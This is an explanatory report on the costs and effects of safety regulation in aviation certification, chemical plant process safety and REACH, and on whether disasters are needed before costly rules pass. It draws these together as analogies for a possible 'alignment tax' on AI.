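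The FAA leaves most of the checking to the companies it regulates. Manufacturers' own employees do more than 90% of the certification work on new aircraft and parts, according to AVweb's *FAA Doesn't Do Most Aircraft Certification Work*. European regulators also rely on manufacturers, though in a different way, according to a 2022 report by GAO, Congress's auditor. Delegation keeps the government's costs down and probably speeds up approval. But a company then largely judges for itself how dangerous its product's failures would be, and it may underestimate the danger, as Boeing did with the flight-control software of the 737 MAX.

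### One in a billion

That judgment matters because the requirements get stricter as the harm a failure could do increases. A failure that only adds to the crew's work may happen fairly often. One that would kill several people, usually by destroying the aircraft, must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA's *AC 25.1309-1B* defines as not expected to happen during the entire life of all aircraft of that type. When engineers put a number on this, they use a probability of about one in a billion per flight hour.

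The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that the overall aim is for failures of an aircraft's systems to cause less than one accident in 10 million flight hours. A large aircraft is assumed to have about 100 possible failures that could each cause a fatal accident, so the limit for each is a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion flight hours.

The target is less extreme than it sounds. A fleet of 5,000 aircraft of one type, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, would fly 375 million hours. If all 100 failures happened exactly as often as the target allows, that fleet would have about 37 accidents. In practice, most of the failures have to be much rarer than the target allows.

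No maker can demonstrate a failure rate of one in a billion per hour by testing, since a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Designers reach it with redundancy, meaning more than one independent way to do the same job. Suppose a control unit fails once in 10,000 hours. The chance that two independent units both fail in the same hour is one in 100 million, which isn't good enough. The chance that three all fail is one in a trillion. Each extra unit costs money and adds weight, so the plane burns more fuel on every flight.

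The calculation is only valid if the units are independent and someone notices when one of them fails. If the backup can fail unnoticed and mechanics check it every 1,000 hours, there is about a 5% chance that it has already failed when the main unit does. The chance of losing both is then about one in 200,000 an hour, 500 times the chance calculated for two working units.

The FAA therefore also requires designers to assume that any single part can fail on any flight, however unlikely that seems, and to show that the result won't be catastrophic. It says a calculation alone is generally not enough to prove that a combination of failures is extremely improbable, because the inputs are too uncertain.

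### Software

Redundancy doesn't help much against software errors, because three computers running the same faulty program will all produce the same error. Regulators instead control how companies write and check the program. The standard they accept is DO-178C, an industry body's 2011 replacement for the similar DO-178B. It sorts software into five levels by the worst effect a fault could have.

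The table shows the permitted failure rate and a rough cost index for each of these levels. The index uses figures from AFuzion, which sells certification services, based on its work on more than 20 drone projects. AFuzion gives the cost increase from each level to the next, and the index multiplies these increases together.

| Worst effect of a failure | Permitted rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives to meet | Cost index (vendor estimate) |
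|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | E | 0 | 100 |
| Minor | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 115 |
| Major | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 155 |
| Hazardous | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 171 |
| Catastrophic | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 179 |

At the higher levels, the company has to trace each piece of code back to a written requirement and remove any code that serves none. Someone other than the programmer has to check much of the work. The testing also gets more demanding. For example, an instruction might raise the wing's air brakes if the plane is on the ground, the throttles are idle and the pilot has armed the system. At level C, one test that makes the instruction run is enough. Level B needs two, one where the brakes rise and one where they don't. Level A needs at least four, because the company has to show that each of the three conditions can change the outcome by itself.

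Regulators pay little attention to level E software. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) points out that some companies apply part of DO-178C to this software anyway, for uniformity or in case they later want to use it for something more critical. So the cost of following the standard isn't always due to regulation.

According to AFuzion, level A software costs about 79% more than software with no safety role and about 15% more than level C software. RTI, another vendor, also says level C costs only modestly less than level A, because it has nine fewer objectives.

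Figures for programmers' output suggest a bigger gap. *A Lean and Highly-automated Model-Based Software Development Process Based on DO-178C/DO-331* (2020) cites a 2009 estimate from the avionics maker Rockwell Collins that one person completes about 15 lines of level C code a day, including the certification work. For level A, *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool for checking software, gives 3 to 12 lines a day. If both are right, a line of level A code takes between 1.25 and 5 times as much work as a line of level C. The survey also gives a cost of about $100 a line, which fits the faster end of its range better. An engineer who costs $1,200 a day would cost $100 a line when writing 12 lines a day, but $400 a line when writing three.

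Other estimates are much higher. A chief executive quoted in Aviation Week's *WHILE IT MIGHT TAKE ONLY ONE MAN-YEAR* said level A code that takes one person a year to write could take six to ten person-years to certify. Aviation Week's *What Is The Certification Tipping Point?* reports that Rockwell Collins spent more on certification than on product development for the first time, partly because it needed approval in several countries.

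These estimates differ so much largely because they start from different baselines. Certification looks enormous when compared with writing code alone, which is only a small part of making decent software. AFuzion's baseline presumably includes the design and testing that a competent company would do for any product, so its 79% is closer to the cost of certification itself, although AFuzion sells certification services and has some reason to make certification look affordable. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison, in which similar teams build the same program with and without the standard.

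The industry has complained about the expense of certification for decades. In *Streamlining Software Aspects of Certification*, Hayhurst, Dorsey and colleagues (1999) collected more than 200 concerns at a workshop, including that nobody knew whether some required activities did any good. They also warned that high costs can make flying less safe by delaying better equipment.

The FAA later funded a search for something cheaper. *Software Assurance Approaches, Considerations, and Limitations* (Heimdahl, Leveson et al., 2016) compared the standard with those of other industries and found no better alternative. It judged avionics software to be "relatively free from errors, albeit quite expensive". It also cites the computer scientist John Rushby, who said in 2013 that every reported incident involving commercial avionics software had come from a mistake in the requirements rather than from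 code that failed to meet them. This suggests that checking code works very well, and that companies would do more good by spending the next dollar on deciding what the software should do.

Better tools have reduced the cost somewhat. Airbus and Dassault replaced some of their tests with mathematical proofs, which Heimdahl and colleagues say saved a lot of money whenever the software changed. The 2020 paper describes a small autopilot switch whose developers relied heavily on automation and completed about 30 lines of code a day, twice the usual rate for level C. But the switch was very simple, and the developers left out some of the slow manual reviews that a real certification requires.

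### What share of a new airliner?

*Development Cycle Time Simulation for Civil Aircraft* (Spitz, Golaszewski and colleagues, 2001) divides the cost of developing a new airliner into five phases: 10% for defining the product, 30% for detailed design, 20% for tooling and factories, 30% for building and ground-testing the first aircraft, and 10% for flight tests. Its model draws on Boeing material and interviews with two design groups.

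The 10% for flight tests is sometimes the closest available figure for the cost of certification, but it measures something different. Manufacturers would test-fly a new airliner even if no law required it, if only to check that it performed as promised. Certification also takes up part of the design and ground-testing phases, which the 10% does not cover. Some test flights also serve commercial purposes. Boeing added about 2,000 hours to the 777's test programme so that the twin-engine plane could fly long routes far from an airport as soon as it entered service. The rules set the standard for such flights, but Boeing chose to meet it early because airlines wanted the routes.

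Certification can make up a large share of an airliner's development cost and still add little to a ticket through that cost. Suppose an airliner costs $10 billion to develop, a tenth of that goes to flight tests, and its maker sells 1,000 of them. Flight tests then cost $1 million per aircraft. If each aircraft carries 200 passengers for 75,000 hours over its life, that is about 7 cents per passenger per flight hour. Even if certification accounted for half of all development spending, it would come to about 33 cents. Interest would raise both figures, which also exclude the cost of carrying, maintaining and staffing everything the rules require.

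The manufacturer has to raise the money years before passengers repay it through fares, which is much harder than adding a little to each fare. Boeing spent about $1.2 billion developing the 747, more than three times the value of its shareholders' stake when the work began. A delay in approval could ruin a company in that position, even if the cost per passenger was trivial.

### Four decisions about cost

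The FAA has to estimate the costs and benefits of each new rule, and its cost estimate can be close to zero even for a rule that requires a lot of work. In 1991 a Lauda Air jet crashed in Thailand after an engine's thrust reverser, which slows a plane on landing, deployed in flight. The fix added redundancy, so that three failures would have to coincide for this to happen, instead of two. The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024) tightened the general rules on hidden failures of this kind, 14 years after an advisory group recommended the change.

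The agency predicted "no or minimal costs" because makers already had to meet nearly identical European rules and because it had imposed some of the same conditions on individual designs for more than twenty years. This is a fair estimate of what the agency's own rule added, but it doesn't measure what the required work costs. If every regulator counted only what it added to the others' requirements, none would count the cost of the requirements they share.

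In 2008, twelve years after a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 and killed 230 people, the FAA required airlines to make tanks less flammable, usually by filling them with nitrogen-rich air. It expected this to cost very roughly $100,000 to $300,000 per aircraft. At $200,000 each, equipping about 2,700 existing planes would cost $540 million. The government then valued a statistical life at $5.8 million, so preventing one more explosion like TWA 800 would be worth about $1.3 billion. The rule would be worth its cost if it prevented one such disaster, but these explosions are so rare that nobody could be sure there would be another without it.

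The stronger cockpit doors that the US government required after the hijackings of September 2001 cost the American fleet about $40 million a year, according to Mark Stewart and John Mueller (2008). They estimated that the doors cost $800,000 per life saved, compared with $180 million for armed air marshals. Both estimates per life saved depend on guesses about how many attacks there would otherwise have been. The doors also created a new danger, because one pilot can use them to lock out the other. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot did this to the captain and flew the plane into a mountain, killing all 150 people on board.

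In 2005 the FAA turned down a requirement for child seats on planes. Children under two can fly free on a parent's lap, where they have little protection in a crash, and accident investigators had long wanted them to have their own seats. The FAA rejected the rule because parents would have had to buy another ticket, and some would have driven instead, which is much more dangerous. Thomas Newman, Brian Johnston and David Grossman (2003) estimated that the requirement would prevent about 0.4 deaths a year in air crashes, and that extra road deaths would cancel this out if more than 5% to 10% of the families switched to driving. The airlines could easily have afforded the rule, since they would have sold more tickets.

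### Why airlines pay

The common explanation that passengers avoid unsafe airlines is only partly true. Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman (1988) found that a fatal crash cost an airline's shareholders about 1% of the company's value on average, but found little sign that passengers stayed away. Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney (1989) found that investors marked down an airline's shares only when the airline was at fault for the crash. Higher insurance premiums accounted for part of that loss.

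Passengers can react strongly in an extreme case. A crash in 1996 killed 110 people on a plane flown by the low-fare airline ValuJet. The airline stopped flying for three months while the FAA examined its safety, and it dropped the ValuJet name the following year. But most passengers can't compare the maintenance of two airlines that have both gone years without a crash.

Insurers and the companies that lease out aircraft reinforce the safety rules. An airline can't operate without insurance, and lessors want their planes back in good condition with complete maintenance records, because otherwise the planes lose much of their resale value. But these firms mainly protect their own money, and a plane can keep its value without every safety device a regulator might want.

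The most convincing explanation is that competitors pay too. Spitz and colleagues say airlines buy the cheapest aircraft that meets their needs, so a maker that added an expensive safety feature on its own might lose the sale. When every aircraft must have the feature, that risk disappears, and airlines can pass most of the cost on in fares.

### Did cheap fares make flying less safe?

American airlines are an unusually good test of whether safety spending can survive price competition. Until 1978 a federal board controlled fares and routes, so an airline could expect its fares to cover its safety costs. Congress then let airlines set their own fares but left the FAA's safety rules in place. Critics expected airlines to spend less on maintenance and training.

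Fares fell, new airlines appeared and several old ones went bankrupt, but the rate of fatal accidents kept falling. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no American passenger airline had a crash that killed more than one person. This is strong evidence against the worst predictions, but it doesn't prove that competition had no effect on safety. Flying was already getting safer before 1978, thanks to better engines, instruments and training, and accidents might have fallen even faster under the old system.

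Nancy Rose (1990) studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable ones had more accidents, particularly among the smaller carriers. The safety rules evidently left airlines some ways to save money at the expense of safety.

Safety was weakest where the rules were looser. After 1978 the large airlines gave up many short routes to commuter carriers, which flew small aircraft under less demanding standards and had a worse safety record. Passengers often bought one ticket for a commuter flight and a connecting flight on a large airline, and may not have known the difference. The FAA did not bring scheduled commuter planes with ten or more seats under the main airline rules until 1997.

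## What were chemical plants made to pay after Seveso and Bhopal?

An aircraft maker has to prove a design only once and can then sell hundreds of copies, but most chemical plants are one of a kind and their owners keep altering them, so a regulator can't just approve a design once. After disasters at Seveso in 1976 and Bhopal in 1984, governments mostly left the choice of equipment to the owners and made them study how their own plants could go wrong. This was cheap. The American workplace regulator expected its version to add less than a tenth of 1% to prices on average, whereas federal standards account for about 6% of the price of a car. But an inspector can't easily tell whether a company has studied its plant well.

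### Two leaks

On Saturday 10 July 1976, a chemical plant near Seveso, north of Milan, was shut down for the weekend with an unfinished batch in a reactor. The mixture kept heating up until a safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin drifted over the town. Nobody died immediately, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a severe skin disease. The authorities took about two weeks to start moving people out.

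On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate, a pesticide ingredient, at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, and set off a reaction. The reaction heated the tank until toxic gas escaped over the city. The company blames sabotage for how the water got in, and its critics blame poor maintenance. OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992) puts the deaths at more than 2,000, and later official counts exceed 5,000.

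The Bhopal plant could have passed an inspection that only checked whether the required safety devices were installed. It had a refrigeration unit to keep the tank cool, a scrubber to neutralise escaping gas and a flare to burn it. But on the night of the leak, the refrigeration was off, the flare was out of service and the scrubber couldn't neutralise all the gas.

### From disclosure to management

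Europe acted first. The Seveso directive of 1982, which also responded to a 1974 explosion at Flixborough in England, required companies with large amounts of listed chemicals to identify their hazards, notify the authorities and plan for emergencies. A second directive in 1996 added requirements for a formal safety management system, regular inspections and controls on building near dangerous sites. A third, in 2012, updated the list of chemicals and gave the public more information.

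The United States began with a disclosure law, the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act of 1986, which made plants report the hazardous chemicals they store, use and release so that their neighbours could prepare. The law is still in force, and AIHA's *EPA Revises Hazardous Chemical Inventory Reporting Regulations* (2026) describes a June 2026 update to its reporting categories.

Reporting a dangerous chemical doesn't make it safer, and accidents continued. In October 1989 an explosion at a Phillips 66 plant in Texas killed 24 people, according to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). Another at an Arco plant killed 17 the following July. That November, Congress amended the Clean Air Act to order two sets of process safety rules, which make chemical plants analyse and manage the risk of fires, explosions and toxic releases. OSHA issued one in 1992 to protect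 workers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued the other, the Risk Management Program, in 1996 to protect people outside the plant.

The two rules impose almost identical prevention requirements on the most dangerous plants. EPA requires less of simpler operations, and very little of a plant that has had no recent accident with off-site effects and whose worst possible release would not reach homes, schools or other public places.

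### What a plant has to do

Congress required fourteen steps in the 1990 law. For example, a company whose resin reactor overheats if its cooling water stops would first have to write down which chemicals it uses, how they can hurt people, and how the equipment works.

The company then carries out a process hazard analysis. A team goes through the plant part by part and asks what would happen if a pump failed, a valve stuck or an operator added an ingredient twice, and what would prevent an accident in each case. If the only safeguard is an operator watching a gauge, the team might recommend an automatic shutdown or a second pump. The company needs a system for acting on these findings.

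The analysis goes out of date as soon as somebody alters the plant, so the company also needs a written procedure for managing changes. At Flixborough, for example, staff had replaced a cracked reactor with a temporary pipe that nobody had properly designed. The pipe gave way, and the explosion killed 28 people. The American rule requires companies to assess a change of this kind before making it, and to check the new equipment before start-up.

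The remaining steps cover training, contractors, maintenance and emergencies. EPA also requires the company to estimate how far a worst-case release could spread and to submit a summary of its whole plan. The company must investigate any incident that caused a major accident or could have, such as a ten-minute loss of cooling water that did no harm.

### Why these rules are hard to enforce

OSHA chose this approach deliberately. After Bhopal it ran special inspections in the chemical industry, and the final report warned that detailed equipment standards "tend to freeze technology" and could discourage companies from doing more than the standards required. No agency could write a good list of required devices for some 25,000 different plants either.

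The drawback is that compliance is hard to verify. NHTSA can buy a car and crash-test it, but a regulator can't test a chemical plant by causing an accident. An inspector can check that a hazard analysis exists, that the right people signed it and that the company resolved its recommendations. To judge whether the analysis missed something important, the inspector has to understand the plant nearly as well as the people who run it. Even then, two competent engineers may disagree about whether a second pump is necessary.

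A company can therefore have all the required documents and still run a dangerous plant. On 23 March 2005, thirteen years after OSHA issued its rule, a cloud of vapour escaped at BP's refinery in Texas City and reached an idling truck. The explosion killed 15 people and injured 180. ISHN's *OSHA Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals* notes that no alarm sounded as the cloud spread. One disaster doesn't prove that the rule failed, since it may have prevented others, but the rule clearly didn't guarantee that a large and wealthy company would manage its hazards.

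### What OSHA expected it to cost

OSHA predicted that its rule would cost $888.7 million a year for the first five years and $405.8 million a year for the next five. That averages about $36,000 a year for each of the 24,939 plants it expected to cover, falling to about $16,000 in the second five years. More than half of the early cost was for hazard analyses, which take a lot of staff time when first done, and another fifth was for managing changes.

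These figures are close to the cost that the rule itself added, because OSHA accounted for what plants already did and left out California, Delaware and New Jersey, which had similar laws. No industry was in full compliance beforehand, but some plants already met more than three-quarters of certain requirements. The total cost of making a chemical plant safe was therefore much higher than the cost of the rule.

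If larger plants passed the whole cost on to their customers, OSHA expected prices to rise by no more than 0.07% on average, and by 0.7% in the worst-affected sector. If the plants absorbed it all, their profits would fall by about 1.2%. The cost would be proportionally higher for plants with fewer than twenty workers, at 0.23% of revenue or 3.4% of profits, because a small firm needs much of the same paperwork as a large one.

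American law allows an OSHA standard to ruin some marginal firms but not to threaten the existence of an industry, and in practice the agency has stopped well short of that limit. It chose a looser limit on cotton dust for weaving because the stricter one might have forced mills to rebuild 90% of their weave rooms. It also relaxed a lead standard for small foundries because about half of them might have gone bankrupt. OSHA's record is therefore poor evidence of the largest cost an industry can bear, since the agency has to avoid getting near it.

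OSHA also expected the rule to pay for itself, because fewer fires and stoppages would save companies $719.9 million a year at first and $1.44 billion a year later. If so, the rule would eventually save them about $1 billion a year on net. We should be suspicious of this estimate, because companies that could save $1.44 billion a year by spending $406 million wouldn't normally need a government to order it. OSHA's explanation is that companies don't know enough about the risks and don't bear the full cost of injuries. Not bearing the full cost of injuries explains why they neglect their workers, but not why they would neglect their own buildings. Ignorance of the risks is a more plausible reason, since a manager who has never seen an explosion may well underestimate the chance of one.

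Oil & Gas Journal's *OSHA Unveils Chemical Process Safety Rules* reported that the 1990 proposal was forecast to cost $637.7 million a year, bring $404.5 million in economic benefits and prevent about 200 deaths. By 1992 the forecast initial cost had risen by 39%, although the number of plants had fallen.

The predicted number of lives saved looks even less certain. OSHA estimated that major accidents with hazardous materials killed an average of 330 people a year between 1983 and 1990. It expected to prevent 40% of these deaths in the first five years and 80% afterwards, or 264 a year. But the four American disasters it lists from 1989 to 1991 killed 51 people in total. If OSHA's estimate is right, most of the 330 must have died in much smaller accidents.

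OSHA made similar predictions for other rules. *Assessing the Accuracy of OSHA's Projections* (Seong and Mendeloff, 2004) compares six of them with later changes in deaths. It notes that the safety standards OSHA had issued since 1987 were together supposed to prevent more than 2,600 deaths a year. About 6,200 Americans died at work in 1992, many of them in road accidents and murders that these standards hardly affected, and about 5,600 died in 2003. Employment grew over that period, so work did become safer, but those totals are hard to reconcile with 2,600 prevented deaths a year.

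### Europe's larger bill

European figures look much higher because they cover far more law. In *Cumulative Cost Assessment for the EU Chemical Industry*, written for the European Commission, Maroulis, de Kettenis and colleagues (2016) estimated that the main EU laws directly cost chemical companies about €9.5 billion a year between 2004 and 2014. This was around 2% of the companies' turnover, 12% of their value added (roughly, sales minus the materials and services they buy) and as much as 30% of their gross operating surplus (a rough measure of profit).

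The total cost covers emissions, energy taxes, labelling and transport as well as safety. Workers' safety accounted for 24% of it, or about 0.5% of turnover, and emissions and industrial processes for 33%. None of the study's seven groups of laws contains the Seveso directives alone, so their cost is included in the total but not given separately. The study reports that companies invested after 2009 partly because they expected the third Seveso directive. Regulatory costs ranged from 2.7% of value added for plastics to 23.2% for pesticides and other farm chemicals.

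These numbers are rough. Maroulis and colleagues collected detailed data from only 31 companies, checked them against a survey of 90, and scaled up assuming that everyone complied fully. They estimated the cost of meeting EU requirements, which is not the same as what companies would have saved without them. Paperwork made up only 10% of the cost, while equipment and running costs made up about 71%. They point out that official forecasts often overlook equipment and running costs because paperwork and fees are easier to estimate.

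### What did REACH cost?

REACH, the EU's main chemicals law, is a rare case where forecasts can be compared with results. Since 2007 it has required companies that make or import a chemical in quantity to register it and supply data on its dangers. It covers chemicals already on the market, which a 1976 American law had largely exempted. It also applies to foreign companies' products sold in Europe. Registration deadlines ran until 2018.

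In 2003 the European Commission forecast that REACH would cost €2.8 billion to €5.2 billion in total over 11 to 15 years and bring health benefits of around €50 billion. It expected registration alone to cost €2.3 billion over 11 years, or 0.04% of the industry's sales. ChemSec's *Industry predicted the costs of REACH* puts the actual cost of registration at €3 billion, or 0.048% of sales. That is about 30% more than the Commission had forecast. The industry association Cefic had forecast about eight times the actual cost, some €22 billion too much.

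ChemSec has an interest in this comparison because it campaigns for stricter chemical rules, and Cefic may have had a broader set of costs in mind. But the Commission's 2018 review, which EU Monitor reproduces, also found that costs were higher than anticipated, especially for the first deadline. The Commission still thought the benefits justified the costs, and estimated the benefits at around €100 billion over 25 to 30 years. As with airbags, the industry's forecast was much too high, while the government's was too low or about right.

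Under REACH, a firm that has already tested a chemical must sell its data to other firms that want to register it. This helps keep registration cheap, because the industry pays for each test only once. Small firms also pay lower fees.

Registration is only part of the cost of regulating chemicals, however. Maroulis and colleagues' figures imply that all the EU's chemicals laws, including those on labelling and pesticides, cost about €2.8 billion a year, ten times the yearly cost of REACH registration. Their study also leaves out the losses when a company withdraws a chemical because registering it would cost more than the company can earn from it, and customers have to find a substitute. As with drugs that nobody developed, these losses don't appear in compliance spending.

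| Rule | Cost per year | Share | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA process safety, years 1–5 (forecast) | $889m | 0.07% of revenue or less, on average, at larger plants | Added by the rule, before savings |
| OSHA process safety, years 6–10 (forecast) | $406m | As above | As above |
| REACH registration (forecast) | €0.21bn | 0.04% of sales | Registration only |
| REACH registration (result) | €0.27bn | 0.048% of sales | Registration only |
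| Main EU laws on chemical firms, 2004–14 (estimate) | €9.5bn | About 2% of turnover | Direct costs, safety and otherwise |

### Did accidents become rarer?

Chemical plants probably became safer, though nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the rules. In later rulemakings, EPA counted about 1,500 reportable accidents at the plants it covers between 2004 and 2013, or 150 a year, and about 490 between 2016 and 2020, or roughly 100 a year. Some of the decline came from a fall in the number of covered plants. Plants only began reporting these accidents because of the 1996 rule, so there is no good record of earlier ones.

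The American Chemistry Council (2026), the industry's trade body, cites "decades of success" in reducing incidents. But *Chemical Accidents Rise as Trump Admin Proposes Weakening Safety Rules* (2026), a notice from the Society of Environmental Journalists, reports that releases that injured or killed people have increased by nearly 50% in recent years. Both claims can be true, since incidents may have fallen for decades before the recent rise.

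Small accidents are common enough to count, but the disasters that prompted these rules are so rare that chance can easily make a good rule look useless or a useless one look effective. Suppose a country averages five disasters a decade and introduces a new rule. If the rule does nothing, there is still about a one-in-eight chance that the next decade brings two or fewer, which would look like a large improvement. If the rule halves the risk, there is about a one-in-nine chance of five or more, which would look like no improvement.

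Counting small accidents instead of large ones helps only if both have the same causes. A company can greatly reduce spills and minor injuries without making a large explosion any less likely.

### A cost that depends on the president

The steps that Congress listed in 1990 have survived every administration since, but EPA's additions to them have not. In January 2017, a week before President Obama left office, EPA issued a rule requiring some plants to consider safer technologies, hire outside auditors after an accident and tell the public more. The Trump administration delayed the new requirements that June. A federal appeals court struck down the delay in August 2018, but by the end of 2019 EPA had rescinded most of the new prevention measures. Most of the key provisions never took effect, according to EPA's history of the rule.

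In March 2024, under President Biden, EPA restored many of them and added more. A year later, the second Trump administration announced that it would reconsider the 2024 rule, and on 24 February 2026 EPA published *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), which would undo much of it. Sidley's *Environmental, Health, and Safety Update* (2026) counts changes in 14 areas. It also reports that industry, states or environmental groups have sued over each new version, and that most of the cases are pending but dormant.

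EPA expects the proposal to save companies about $240 million a year in 2022 dollars, an average of about $20,000 for each of the nearly 12,000 plants in the programme. Roughly $168 million of the savings would come from dropping the 2024 rule's requirement that some plants adopt safer technology rather than only analyse it. Outside audits, which might help with enforcement, cost at most $7.5 million a year. EPA suggests either dropping them at once or keeping a modified version for ten years.

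EPA's main argument is that no specific data show that the requirements it wants to cut have reduced accidents or would do so. Asking for such data is reasonable when a rule costs $240 million a year. But Beveridge & Diamond's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* notes that several of the affected obligations were not due to begin until May 2027, so they can't have prevented any accidents yet. If each administration cancels its predecessor's rule before it takes effect, there will never be data on whether the requirements work.

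Spencer Fane's *EPA Proposes Significant Revisions to Risk Management Program Regulations* (2026) reported in August that the comment period had closed and that EPA was expected to finish the rule later in the year. EPA does not appear to have finished it by early December, so the 2024 requirements remain in place. A plant manager deciding whether to spend money on them has good reason to wait. A company that replaced a dangerous process early, as the 2017 or 2024 rule encouraged, may have spent money that its competitors will never have to spend.

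## Does a costly safety rule need a disaster first?

Several costly safety rules followed disasters, but some came without one, and many disasters have changed very little. Europe and the United States wrote their chemical safety rules after Seveso, Bhopal and a series of American explosions. Congress passed its main drug laws after poisonings and created the Federal Aviation Agency after airliners collided. If governments imposed expensive safety rules only after many people had died, a large alignment tax might be politically impossible until AI had caused a catastrophe.

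### How a disaster changes what can pass

Political scientists use the term "focusing event" for a sudden, visible disaster that moves a problem up the political agenda. John Kingdon coined it in 1984 as part of a wider theory, which *During Disaster* (DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021) summarises. Kingdon pictured three streams: problems competing for attention, policies experts have already worked out, and politics, meaning who holds power and the public mood. A law becomes possible when the three come together, usually briefly. A disaster can push a problem to the front, but somebody still needs to have a policy ready.

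Thomas Birkland tightened the definition of a focusing event in 1997 so that researchers could test it. The event is sudden and fairly rare, it harms or threatens a definable place or group, and the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. He calls it a "potential" focusing event because nobody can tell in advance how much attention it will get.

Safety rules normally meet more opposition than support, because the firms that would pay for a rule know roughly how much it would cost them, while the people it would save don't know that it would save them. After a disaster, the victims and their families are known, and a legislator who had been quietly blocking a bill has to oppose it publicly to keep it from passing.

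Birkland, in *After Disaster*, compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Outrage over the Exxon Valdez oil spill of 1989 ended fourteen years of deadlock in Congress over oil spill law. Three Mile Island had less definite results, because its effects were hard to see and nuclear politics was already polarised. (It did change what the nuclear regulator demanded, but the regulator didn't need a vote in Congress for that.)

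The opportunity doesn't last. Elliott and co-authors found that natural disasters affected how American politicians voted on environmental laws for only about two years.

### Four disasters and the proposals that were waiting

| Disaster | Harm | Work already under way | Law signed | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elixir Sulfanilamide, October 1937 | 105 deaths | Bill in Congress since 1933 | June 1938 | 8 months |
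| Thalidomide, American news reports of July 1962 | 17 American babies with birth defects, thousands more abroad | Senate hearings since 1959 | October 1962 | 3 months |
| Grand Canyon collision, June 1956 | 128 deaths | Presidential study since February 1956 | August 1958 | 26 months |
| Colgan Air crash, February 2009 | 50 deaths | Investigators' recommendations since 1990 | August 2010 | 18 months |

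In 1937 a Tennessee company decided to sell sulfanilamide, a good treatment for streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The law didn't require toxicity tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and smell. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) describes how FDA staff traced druggists, salesmen and patients across the country and recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons the company had made. They had the legal power to seize it only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol, rather than a "solution".

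When sulfanilamide killed about a hundred people, many of them children, in a few weeks, Congress had settled most of its arguments over a new drug law, but the bill was stuck. The FDA credits the public outcry with pushing the bill through and strengthening its drug provisions. Other medicines had already killed people without having this effect, but those harms had built up slowly. The FDA's commissioner pointed out at the time that dinitrophenol had caused deaths and blindness for years and that cinchophen had caused fatal liver damage.

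It took the thalidomide disaster to get Senator Estes Kefauver's drug bill through Congress. When he opened his hearings in 1959, he was mainly interested in high drug prices and misleading advertising, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. His original bill didn't have enough support in the Senate, as *Orphans in the Market* notes. Then Americans learned that the drug, a sedative, had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children abroad, and that its maker had given it to 1,200 American doctors while waiting for approval. Kefauver added provisions the FDA had drafted, and both houses passed the bill unanimously, without most of its price measures.

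The 1962 law's most expensive requirement, proof that a drug works, had little to do with the thalidomide disaster. Thalidomide worked as a sedative but was unsafe, and an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, had already kept it off the American market under the 1938 law. The disaster won votes for the requirement but gave little reason to adopt it. *Path dependency and the rescuing of the biomedical research enterprise* describes the 1938 and 1962 laws as "crisis-driven regulatory panic", and argues that the animal tests they encouraged could have missed thalidomide, which doesn't cause birth defects in rats or mice. "Panic" seems unfair to the 1962 law, which followed three years of hearings, but the requirements did fit the disaster poorly.

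The Grand Canyon collision killed everyone on two airliners whose crews had both followed the rules. Outside the supervised airways, pilots were responsible for seeing and avoiding other planes. A controller had reports that both planes were at 21,000 feet and expected to cross the same line on the map at 10:31, but he had no duty to warn them and didn't. The government already knew the system was inadequate. Four months earlier, President Eisenhower had appointed Edward Curtis, a retired general, to plan a better one.

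According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Federal Aviation Policy Under President Eisenhower*, the crash led Curtis to issue some of his recommendations early, and Congress set up a temporary board in August 1957. Officials planned to propose a permanent agency in January 1959. But two more collisions killed 61 people in the spring of 1958, and members of Congress introduced bills the day after the second. Eisenhower signed the law creating the agency that August. The disasters probably led to the agency being created a year or so earlier, and it might well have been created without them.

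They did much less to make the industry pay. Eisenhower asked Congress three times for higher fuel taxes, so that airway users would bear more of the cost of running the airways. Congress approved nothing similar until 1970.

The Colgan Air crash near Buffalo, New York, shows a mismatch between disaster and rule like the one after thalidomide. The victims' families lobbied for almost 18 months and won a law on pilots' training, rest and experience. It raised the minimum experience for airline pilots from 250 flight hours to 1,500, as Frontline's *Airline Safety* reports. But both Colgan pilots would have met the new standard, since the captain had 3,379 hours and the first officer 2,244, according to *Testimony of the Honorable Mark V. Rosenker*. The captain had failed several flight tests earlier in his career. Investigators had recommended in 1995 that airlines look more closely at the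 pilots they hired, and the 2010 law did order a database of pilots' records. Ten years later, that was the one provision the FAA hadn't finished, according to the Families of Continental Flight 3407's *Ushered in Unprecedented Era of Aviation Safety*.

### Rules that came without a disaster

Cars kill people a few at a time, so no single crash was likely to become a focusing event. Around 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads by the mid-1960s. Senator Abraham Ribicoff opened hearings on car safety in 1965, and that November Ralph Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed*, which blamed many of the deaths on the design of the cars. General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life, and in March 1966 its president, James Roche, had to apologise for this at one of Ribicoff's hearings. The car safety act became law that September.

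The scandal had some of the same effect as a disaster. It was sudden, everyone heard about it at once, and it embarrassed the industry just as Congress was considering a bill. It fits Kingdon's looser definition of a focusing event, which includes powerful symbols, but not Birkland's, which requires harm or the threat of it. Congress may have needed a shock, but not one that killed people.

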